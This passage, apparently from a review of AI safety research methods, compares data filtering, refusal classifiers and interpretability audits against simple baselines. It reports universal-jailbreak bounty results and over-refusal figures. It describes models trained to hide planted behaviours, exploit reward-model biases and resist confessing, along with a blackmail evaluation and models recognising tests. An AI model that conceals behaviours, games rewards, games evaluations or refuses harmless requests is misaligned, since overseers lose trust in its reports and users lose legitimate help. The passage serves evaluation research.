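Researchers now test finer filters and combinations, mostly using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens and kept the rest of each document. Their filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the model did as well as one trained on unfiltered data with about a thirtieth of the computation.

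They also measured how much fine-tuning each safeguard withstood, which allows a comparison with earlier work:

| Study | Filter | Compared with | Fine-tuning withstood, relative to the comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Whole documents | RMU | 1.5 times |
| Rathi and Radford | Individual tokens | RMU | 13 times |
| *Beyond Data Filtering* | Strict filter | RMU | At least 7 times |
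| O'Brien and colleagues | Whole documents | Circuit breaking and similar | Over 10 times |

In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), the unlearned model recovered within 50 steps and the strictly filtered one after 350. Filtering did better in every comparison, but the low figure for whole documents in Rathi and Radford's study is a reason for developers to be cautious about assuming a tenfold advantage. The studies used different models, subjects and definitions of recovery.

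Filtering could also make a model harder to control, since a model trained without text on a subject might fail to identify the questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions. The model with token filtering refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

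The newest method in this group does beat the filter. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, remove medical documents from the training data and then use some of them in reverse. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting the removed text. They measured how many tokens of medical text it took to bring a model with about a billion weights back to the level of an unfiltered one:

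| Safeguard | Tokens of fine-tuning needed |
|---|---|
| Document filter | 0.10 million |
| Document filter plus RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filter | 0.23 million |
| Document filter plus suppression during training | 2.09 million |

The baselines are well chosen. RMU is applied to a model trained on filtered data, so the table shows how much each method adds to the filter. Suppression during training adds by far the most, with little loss of general ability. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and suppression's advantage over the token filter on medical questions disappeared with longer fine-tuning.

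These counts are far below O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million tokens, probably largely because the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, and a model can pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns enough facts to pass an exam.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls data filtering one of the most durable defences available for published models and recommends using it alongside other defences.

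### Refusal training and classifiers

A company that keeps its model's weights private can let the model learn dangerous facts and try to stop it from sharing them. Refusal training does this by fine-tuning the model to decline harmful requests. The alternative is a classifier, a separate model that reads each exchange and blocks the harmful ones.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's system. The researchers write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution. A language model uses the list to generate thousands of example requests and answers, and the researchers fine-tune classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's message. Another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway through.

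Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the version they attacked refused about 44% of all traffic to the company's chatbot, which made it useless as a product.

An improved version of the classifiers did much better. In an automated test on chemical weapons, 86% of attacks succeeded against a model with refusal training alone, and fewer than 5% succeeded against one with the classifiers added. The classifiers raised refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

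Sharma and colleagues also tested a simpler filter, a general-purpose model prompted to judge the exchange. They tried it with no examples, with 32 examples and with written reasoning. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks than any of these versions, refused less real traffic and cost less to run. They cost less partly because they used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used for the prompted filters. Testing a prompted Haiku would have shown how much the training itself contributed.

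A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported three successors. The exchange classifier reads the answer together with the question. In the two-stage system, a classifier that takes little compute reads everything and passes the suspicious 10% or so to a better one. The production system's first stage is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reuses activations the chatbot has already computed, so it adds almost no compute.

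| System | Computing cost, relative to the old design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new system uses far less compute, but the size of the reported improvements depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any system in the table. Relative to the old design, the reduction is about 29-fold. They also compare the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but their own version of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of that improvement did not come from the new architecture.

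An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are most affected. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for dangerous biological sequences, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences and 82.8% of the toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% and 76.4%. These figures don't show whether refusal training or a classifier caused the refusals, but a biologist would find Sonnet 5 far more frustrating, and it refused only slightly more of the toxins.

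### Why the tester has to adapt

An attacker who meets a refusal tries something else, whereas malnutrition doesn't change in response to a trial's design. A static test, which uses a fixed set of questions or attacks, doesn't measure how attackers adapt.

Static tests can make a simple baseline look better than it is. The filter that looked for authors' names scored almost perfectly because nearly every question in the benchmark named exactly one author. Thaker and colleagues treat its score as a sign that the benchmark was too easy, and don't recommend the filter as a real safeguard.

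Tests that reuse old attacks can also make a new method look better than it is. Sharma and colleagues tested their improved classifiers on people's attempts to get past the earlier version. The improved classifiers stopped more of these attempts, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody had been trying to get past the improved version.

The choice of attacks also affects the comparator's score. On a sample of those attempts, only about 14% succeeded against refusal training alone, but only about 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, probably because people had altered their questions so much to get past the classifiers. In the automated test, the researchers had removed attacks that failed against such a model, and 86% succeeded against refusal training. In both tests, then, refusal training stopped only about one in seven or eight of the attacks that would otherwise have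 worked, though the two results would look contradictory without the comparison to the model with no safety training.

In a fair test, each defence faces its own attackers, who know how it works and have the same time and pay. As with consistency training, testers should tune the defences to the same refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues tuned the old design and the exchange classifier this way, using a public collection of conversations.

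But their attackers did not put equal effort into each system, and serious vulnerabilities were rare. If the production system had been as weak as the old design, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four vulnerabilities on average. The attackers found one, which is encouraging, but chance alone could produce a result that low about one time in nine. So the evidence that the new system is cheaper is much stronger than the evidence that it is safer. Bounty programmes can also miss vulnerabilities that more skilled people would find, and experts outside this programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system.

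An attacker who has a model's published weights can adapt by choosing how to fine-tune it. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model at the learning rate that restored its knowledge fastest, as did Glarou and Jaggi. Using one fixed rate could have favoured some safeguards over others, just as it favoured one fine-tuning method over the other when LoRA was compared with PiSSA.

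## Comparing interpretability tools with simple classifiers and direct questions

Sparse autoencoders have usually done worse than linear probes, which are much simpler, at detecting concepts in a model's activations. Other tools that read activations have helped find planted behaviours that an AI investigator missed when chatting with the model, but better prompting usually found more. Activations have been most informative when a model seems to recognise that it is being tested but doesn't write this down, although the researchers who found this did not compare their tool with asking the model directly.

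### What a detector has to beat

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. Some of their tools can serve as detectors, for instance to flag a harmful request or uncover a hidden habit. A developer has several simpler options for these jobs:

| Detector | What it uses | What it needs in advance | Cost of each check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | The transcript | Labelled examples | A small model reads the text |
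| Another model as judge | The transcript | A written instruction | A large model reads the text |
| Direct question to the model | The transcript and the model | A question | One more short reply |
| Linear probe | Activations | Labelled examples | Almost nothing |

A linear probe needs activations, so only someone who can run the model's weights can use one. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

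**p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + b))**

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the text is, say, a harmful request. Fitting w and b to labelled examples in this way is called logistic regression, and it takes very little computation.

The right baseline depends on what the developer wants to show. A new way of reading activations should beat a linear probe on the same activations. To show that activations reveal something the text doesn't, the developer has to compare the tool with a good reader of the text, such as a capable model given the whole transcript and a carefully written question.

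### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. A low threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones. The ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic) plots the share of harmful texts caught against the share of harmless texts flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under this curve, or AUC, has a simple meaning:

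**AUC = the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one**

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Suppose three harmful texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes 12 pairs of one harmful and one harmless text. The harmful text scores higher in ten of them. In the other two, the harmful texts that scored 0.6 and 0.4 are paired with the harmless text that scored 0.7. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the harmful text scores higher, so here it is 10 ÷ 12, or about 0.83.

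A detector with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 12 is right. A company choosing between detectors should therefore also compare how much each one catches at the false-alarm rate the company can handle.

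When the task is a whole investigation, researchers usually report how often the investigator reaches the right answer. The tool's contribution, called uplift, is the success rate with the tool minus the rate without it.

### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

An autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so the features can't contain any information about a text that isn't already in the activations. But they might make that information easier to use. If one feature stands for basketball, a classifier trained on the features could learn to recognise texts about basketball from a handful of examples, while a probe on raw activations might need hundreds.

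Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B and recorded the activations at the last token. For the autoencoder probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a logistic regression to those features alone.

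They compared it with five ordinary methods that use the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on a compressed version of the activations, a nearest-neighbour method, decision trees and a small neural network. They chose the settings for each method from ten options.

Then they tested how much someone who already had these five methods would gain by adding autoencoder probes. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best AUC on validation data and reported its AUC on separate test data. They did this first with the five methods alone, and again with autoencoder probes added. Using separate data to choose the method protected the comparison from the winner's curse.

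With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, this procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. An extra option can lower the result because a method sometimes wins on the validation data by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little benefit in such easy conditions, so they also tried four harder ones:

| Condition | What they changed | Effect of using autoencoder probes |
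|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced examples | 5% to 95% of examples were "yes" | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average improvement |
| Changed texts | Test texts differed from training texts, for example in language | Often worse |

In the tests with wrong labels and changed texts, the study compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation data no longer resembled the test data.

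One of the changed-text tasks was to recognise the phrase "living room" after the text's language changed. The autoencoder probe relied on a feature for mentions of living rooms, but also on one for scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC by 0.024, so the feature labels helped to explain why the probe did badly. Kantamneni and colleagues also used features to spot mislabelled data and misleading patterns in datasets, but simpler methods gave similar results.

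The features that sparse autoencoders find may be poor approximations of the concepts a model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

AxBench, the benchmark on which prompting beat steering, also tested how well methods detect a concept in a text. Methods that use activations did best, including the simple difference of averages, but autoencoder features were not among the best. Activations can therefore be useful for detecting a concept even when changing them is a poor way to control the model.

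Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on a task closer to safety. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. Autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which the team described as cheap and very effective. This and similar findings led the team to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. But linear probes also read the model's activations, so the result favours a simple way of using a model's internals over a complicated one. It doesn't show that reading the text would have been enough.

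By December 2025 the team had gone further. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it described moving from trying to reverse-engineer models to working on safety problems where it could measure progress. Its leader, Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, pointed to Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises when it is being tested, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

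### Finding planted behaviours

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and an investigator tries to find it. Since the researchers know what the behaviour is, they can measure how much each tool helps the investigator.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, into 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours, using a weaker and a stronger method.

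The investigator was another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write up to 25,000 tokens while questioning the target, then had to make ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of target and tool. The baseline investigator could only chat with the target and set its standing instructions.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
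|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer someone else began, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The improvement came from the helper model. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat. Honesty steering worsened the results because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

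Five of the tools read or changed activations, among them sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. Their average uplift depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| How the target learned its behaviour | Weaker training against confessing | Stronger training against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
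| From conversations | Less than 1 point | −3.8 points |

The success rate rose 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9%. Continuing plain text with a helper reached 86.6% on the same models. This technique works especially well on models trained on documents. Even the best text-only tools added little when the target model had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

Activation tools helped a lot in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Ordinary chat uncovered this in one of 16 runs, an autoencoder in eight, and an activation oracle in 14. But two of the text-only tools with a helper succeeded in 15 runs, so an evaluator who compared the oracle only with ordinary chat would have overrated it. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. None of the activation tools helped to find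 this, but having the model write users' messages, with a helper, revealed it in 15 runs on one version and 14 on another.

The comparison did not hold total computation equal. The 25,000-token limit covered only what the investigator wrote, so work by the helper and the oracle did not count towards it. An investigator that could only chat might have closed part of the gap if it had been given the same extra computation.

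The researchers also used 12 of the 56 models to improve their tools, including the one that was sceptical of regulation. All 12 had the weaker training against confessing, the setting where activation tools did best. Some of that gain may not carry over to new models. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), which compared text-only and activation methods on models that keep a secret, took the safer approach of tuning both kinds on a separate validation set.

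These success rates are intention-to-treat effects, since they include runs in which the investigator ignored the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without a helper, the investigator never used it. The investigator also sometimes failed to use good evidence. One target cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers, and the autoencoder showed features for the format of such problems, but the investigator still asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. A developer can check separately whether the tool's output is informative.

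### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find in activations, because a short round of fine-tuning can leave clear traces. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked at odd behaviours that models already had.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function that picks a random number. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 answers the model gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9. The inputs were named "max" and "min" in the code. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 answers, so the misleading names probably caused it.

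Karvonen and colleagues built a prediction test from thousands of such investigations. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it to estimate the probability that the change would substantially alter the behaviour. The baseline had only the transcript, while other versions could also query a tool up to five times: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences.

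None of the tools improved the predictions for either target model, whether GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made them. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning each tool's prompts and settings, so careless use is unlikely to be the only reason the tools failed to help.

The tools influenced the predictions, but they helped the predictor in some cases and misled it in others. Their output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that would change and the behaviour in question, but didn't connect the two. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour.

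A developer with access to the model can change the prompt and see what happens, which is an even better baseline than the transcript. A full investigation with several such experiments cost about $1 to $2. Activation tools could still help suggest which change to try, but this test could not measure whether they do, because it supplied the suggestion.

### What the transcript leaves out

If a model behaves well in a safety test because it has recognised the test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Developers can search its written reasoning for signs that it recognised the test, but the model may not have written this down.

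Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for such signs in Claude Opus 4.6. Their tool consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the one under study. The first turns an activation, h, into a written description, z. The second, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the difference between the two:

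**loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²**

A description that leaves out something important makes the activation harder to rebuild. But this formula doesn't require the description to be true, and the tool does make false claims about the text. It is more reliable on general themes than on details, and a claim that appears at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be right.

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail the engineer. In one transcript, Claude declined and didn't mention a test, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

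Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then measured test awareness across 16 evaluations. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if any of the 50 activation descriptions indicated it. They also checked whether the model had mentioned a test in writing. The model did so in more than 5% of responses in only one evaluation. The activation measure exceeded 5% in ten evaluations, and in seven of those the model had never mentioned a test.

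The tool also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. With so few conversations, the true rate could be between about 0.5% and 14%, so a figure slightly above 5% is weak evidence on its own. Two experiments make the overall finding more convincing. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in all of them. When they steered the model towards or away from treating a conversation as a test, the measure moved in the expected direction in all six evaluations they tried.

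Reading the text worked better on the blackmail test. The model often wrote that it suspected a test, but its responses were thousands of tokens long, and the 50 sampled tokens mostly came from other passages.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not report a test of the most obvious alternative, asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was an evaluation. They prefer activations because the model might not work out the answer until asked, and because it might lie. Both reasons are plausible, but a comparison would show how much they matter. Fifty descriptions of about 500 tokens each would cost about 25 cents at the $10 per million tokens assumed in the earlier chatbot example, while asking the question would cost about one cent for a transcript of 5,000 tokens. Training adds to the tool's cost, and for Gemma-3-27B the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

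The researchers also ran an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's training documents included an invented study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One bias favoured recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. To succeed, an investigator had to discover that the model's odd behaviours came from its knowledge of the biases.

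Investigators using the natural language autoencoder and ordinary conversation could find this cause without seeing any training data, which had not been reliably possible with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They showed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting reward models.

Searching the training data was a strong baseline. Investigators who could search only the pretraining documents often typed in "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once, and the new tool added nothing. Those who could search all the training data did worse, because they looked mainly in the later fine-tuning data. The tool helped this group, but telling them to search the pretraining documents first might have helped too. The tool has a clearer advantage for an auditor who has a model's weights but not its training data.

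The tool has also helped researchers trace a fault that nobody planted. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker long before it switched languages. This led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. A program that compared the language of each prompt and answer could have found the same examples, but someone would first have had to think of running it.

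### Where these tools stood at the end of 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to explain models completely, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Some monitors that Anthropic uses in production are already based on tools that translate activations into words, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

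One reason for the change is that Lindsey expects reading a model's outputs and reasoning to catch fewer problems in future. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported a similar trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A judge that reads the transcript becomes a weaker baseline as visible reasoning becomes less informative.

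An activation tool could therefore start to outperform a judge that reads transcripts, even if the tool doesn't improve. Suppose the tool catches 70% of bad behaviour and the judge catches 85%. If the judge catches only 60% on the next model and the tool still catches 70%, the tool becomes the better choice. But a new model's activations may also be harder to read.

Linear probes are likely to be useful in either case because they cost little to run. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect reward hacking in real time. A company could run such a probe on everything an agent does and send only the suspicious cases to a more expensive judge, much as Anthropic's filters do with harmful requests. The company could test this arrangement by checking whether it catches more than the judge would by reading a random sample for the same total cost.

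## Checking whether safety papers report these comparisons

Eight recent safety papers all report how the untreated model performs and how much capability it loses under the method, but only two clearly test a prompt on its own. The sample is small and probably makes the field look better than it is, and a search found no systematic count of baselines in AI safety papers. Three audits in other areas of machine learning found that most of the improvements they examined were measured against weak baselines, or shrank or disappeared against strong ones.

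### A checklist for any safety paper

| Item | What the paper should report | What stays hidden without it |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | The same model's score with no safety method | Whether any of the methods had an effect |
| Prompt only | The best of several written instructions | Whether a few sentences would have done as well |
| Plain fine-tuning on the same data | The result of ordinary training on the method's own examples | Whether the gain came from the examples or from the new procedure |
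| Filter, if a company controls access to the model | The result of blocking the same requests or answers | Whether the model needed changing at all |
| Matched compute | Examples, training compute and extra tokens for each method | Whether extra spending produced the gain |
| Equal tuning | How many settings or wordings the researchers tried for each method | Whether the baseline did badly because nobody tuned it |
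| Capability cost | General ability, and refusals of harmless requests | Whether the model became safer by becoming less useful |
| Held-out or adaptive test | Results on new questions, or against attackers who know the method | Whether the gain survives outside the tests used in development |

Papers often put these comparisons outside the main results. For example, the comparison in *ThinkSafe* that gives a rival method the same prompts is in an appendix. A reader who can't find a comparison should check the ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method at a time) and the appendices before concluding that the researchers never ran it.

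The phrase "fair comparison" is not enough to answer the items on compute and tuning, because researchers use it in different ways. In most of its experiments, *ThinkSafe* called a comparison fair if each rival kept its original training settings, even though the rivals then used different amounts of data. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) also called its comparison fair. For two models it used published versions trained with a rival method, SafeChain, and it trained the others using the settings from the SafeChain paper. Settings that suit one model may not suit another, as Mahadik found for DPO. A paper with enough room should report results with both the original settings, which show how a method performs as its inventors described it, and matched settings, which show whether its central idea is better.

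### The missing count

The closest existing audits of AI safety research don't measure whether papers report these comparisons. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Tests of worst-case behaviour were concentrated in a few areas, such as red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

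Two other audits looked at benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) compared the influence and code quality of 31 papers that introduce safety benchmarks with those of 382 other safety papers. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examines whether published evaluations reflect what AI can do now, since a paper may report results for a model that newer ones have long surpassed. This problem also affects prompt baselines, because newer models may follow instructions better.

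### Eight papers from 2025 and 2026

The next table lists a convenience sample of papers from 2025 and 2026. Each proposes a way to make a chatbot or an AI agent safer by training a model, and describes its comparisons in enough detail to check them. The papers came from searches for work on baselines, so they probably report more comparisons than a typical safety paper.

Five of them are familiar: Irpan and colleagues on consistency training, Wichers and colleagues on inoculation prompting, the paper on FATE, Chen and colleagues on automated alignment researchers, and Sharma and colleagues on Constitutional Classifiers. The other three are new:

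- Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, use a sparse autoencoder to choose the starting values of the weights that LoRA adds to a model. They call the method SAILS.
- Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, train a model to reason about a request before answering. They then apply a version of DPO that weights the reasoning and the answer separately.
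- Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, have an AI attacker write 1,000 successful jailbreaks. A larger model explains how each one works, and the model they want to protect trains on the explanations. They call the method AdvSafe.

Each count is a minimum, since some papers may report more in their appendices.

| Item | Papers that clearly report it | Count |
|---|---|---|
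| Untreated model | All | 8 of 8 |
| Prompt only | Wang, Wichers | 2 of 8 |
| Plain or simpler training on the same prompts | Wang, Hu, Shen, Irpan, Wichers, FATE | 6 of 7 |
| Simple filter | Sharma | 1 of 8 |
| Matched compute | Wichers, Chen | 2 of 8 |
| Equal tuning | Irpan, Chen | 2 of 8 |
| Capability cost | All | 8 of 8 |
| Held-out or adaptive test | Wang, Hu, Shen, Chen, Sharma | 5 of 8 |

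The third row has only seven papers because Sharma and colleagues train a separate classifier and leave the chatbot alone.

These papers are better at reporting items that safety researchers have discussed for years, such as how much a method reduces capability, than items that would reveal a simpler alternative. Hu and colleagues compare their method with nine kinds of baseline, and Shen and colleagues compare theirs with an untreated model and five other methods, but neither list includes a prompt. Chen and colleagues had no prompt-only control either.

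All eight papers measure some loss of usefulness, but a paper can get full marks on this item and still miss some kinds of loss. The five usefulness tests in Shen and colleagues' main comparison cover mathematics and general knowledge, so a model could keep its scores on all five and still refuse a harmless question about household chemicals. The papers by Irpan and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues did measure unnecessary refusals.

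Eight papers are too few to estimate how common any of this is. Even if they were a random sample, a count of two in eight would be compatible with a true share from about 3% to 65%.

### Two numbers to take from each paper

A reader can get a good sense of a result by calculating the gain over both the untreated model and the strongest simple baseline. The next table does this for the three new papers. The first row gives the share of safe answers (higher is better), and the other two give the share of attacks that succeeded (lower is better).

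| Paper and model | Untreated | Strongest simple baseline | New method | Gain over untreated | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | 57.6% | 94.2% (prompt) | 99.6% | 42.0 points | 5.4 points |
| Hu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.0% | 1.0% (safety fine-tuning, then standard DPO) | 0.8% | 38.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Shen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 27.4% (fine-tuning on a fixed refusal) | 6.7% | 60.0 points | 20.8 points |

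All three methods look excellent compared with the untreated model. Compared with a simple baseline, the first gives a modest gain, the second gives almost none on this model, and the third gives a large one.

SAILS passes the prompt test, producing more safe answers than the prompt on all three models in the paper, by 5 to 9 points. The prompt did about as well as fine-tuning all of the model's weights, which scored one to two points higher on two models and two points lower on the other. The abstract reports a 7.4-point lead for SAILS over full fine-tuning on Gemma-2-9B, but the prompt was the stronger baseline on that model, and SAILS beat it by 5.4 points.

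The prompt probably worked less well than it would for a company, because Wang and colleagues tested it on base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions. Barez and colleagues note that prompting works better on models that follow instructions well. The instruction-trained versions of the same models gave 94.6% to 98.2% safe answers without any added prompt. Wang and colleagues don't report results for those versions with the prompt added, although most companies would choose that option.

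Tuning may also have helped SAILS. All the LoRA-style methods used the same learning rate, which can favour one method over another, as the comparison of LoRA with PiSSA showed. On Gemma-2-2B, Wang and colleagues compared versions of SAILS with and without its two main components, and their headline figure is the best version's score on the same test. Selecting the highest score in this way can overstate performance (the winner's curse), although luck is unlikely to explain all of the nine-point lead over the prompt.

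Hu and colleagues' method beat safety fine-tuning and standard DPO by margins ranging from 0.2 points on Llama-3.1-8B to 5.7 points on the older Llama-2-7B. On Llama-3.2-3B the margin was about half a point, and the simpler training left the model slightly more useful. The rate of successful attacks on that model varied from 0.6% to 7.6% depending on the new method's learning rate, so a half-point lead could easily come from tuning.

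The method's biggest advantage in usefulness was on Mistral-7B, where it scored 54.7% and standard DPO scored 41.45%. But the paper reports the same 41.45% average and the same spread for standard DPO on Llama-2-7B. One of the two entries may be a copying error, so the advantage on Mistral is uncertain until someone checks them.

A control trained on the same data may be much weaker than the best simple alternative. In a careful control, Shen and colleagues trained a model on the same 1,000 jailbreaks as AdvSafe, but with plain refusals and no explanations, and 62.6% of attacks still succeeded. The explanations therefore account for most of AdvSafe's benefit over that control. But judging AdvSafe by this comparison alone would overrate it, because fine-tuning on a fixed refusal, with the same number of examples, reduced successful attacks to 27.4%.

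The strongest attack in the paper, an AI attacker built by Shen and colleagues, succeeded 72.8% of the time against the untreated model and 18.0% against AdvSafe, but the paper doesn't report how it did against the simpler methods. Another attack, which adds strings of nonsense text chosen by an algorithm, succeeded 1.25% of the time against AdvSafe and 3.75% against the fixed refusal. That gap is much smaller than the one on the standard benchmarks, so we can't infer the missing results from the benchmarks.

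The comparison matched the number of examples but not the cost. AdvSafe's examples required an AI attacker that could make 20 or more attempts per jailbreak, and a large model to explain each success. *ThinkSafe*, one of the rivals, trains a model on refusals that the model writes itself, which should be much cheaper. With the same budget, it could have had far more than 1,000 examples. Wang and colleagues also matched the training data and the number of trained weights, but they started with a sparse autoencoder that somebody else had paid to train.

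### What audits found in other fields

Engineers have used standard numerical methods for decades to solve the equations that describe how fluids move, and many researchers now train neural networks to solve them faster. In the largest of the three audits, *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) checked whether the networks are faster.

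Their first rule was to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, since a standard solver also gets faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. This serves the same purpose as matching costs in a cash trial, or matching refusal rates in a test of jailbreak defences. Their second rule was to use an efficient standard solver.

McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared a network's speed with a standard solver's, and 76 of them reported that the network was faster. Of those 76, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, two more may have, and 14 appeared to be fair. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller improvements.

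They then repeated ten of the comparisons with better baselines. In seven, the standard solver beat the network. One widely cited network had seemed 1,000 times faster than the standard method but turned out to be seven times faster. Another had seemed 80 times faster but turned out to be slightly slower.

The 79% depends on two researchers' judgement, but they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure. They also left out a popular type of network that standard solvers were already known to beat. Including it would probably have made the field look worse.

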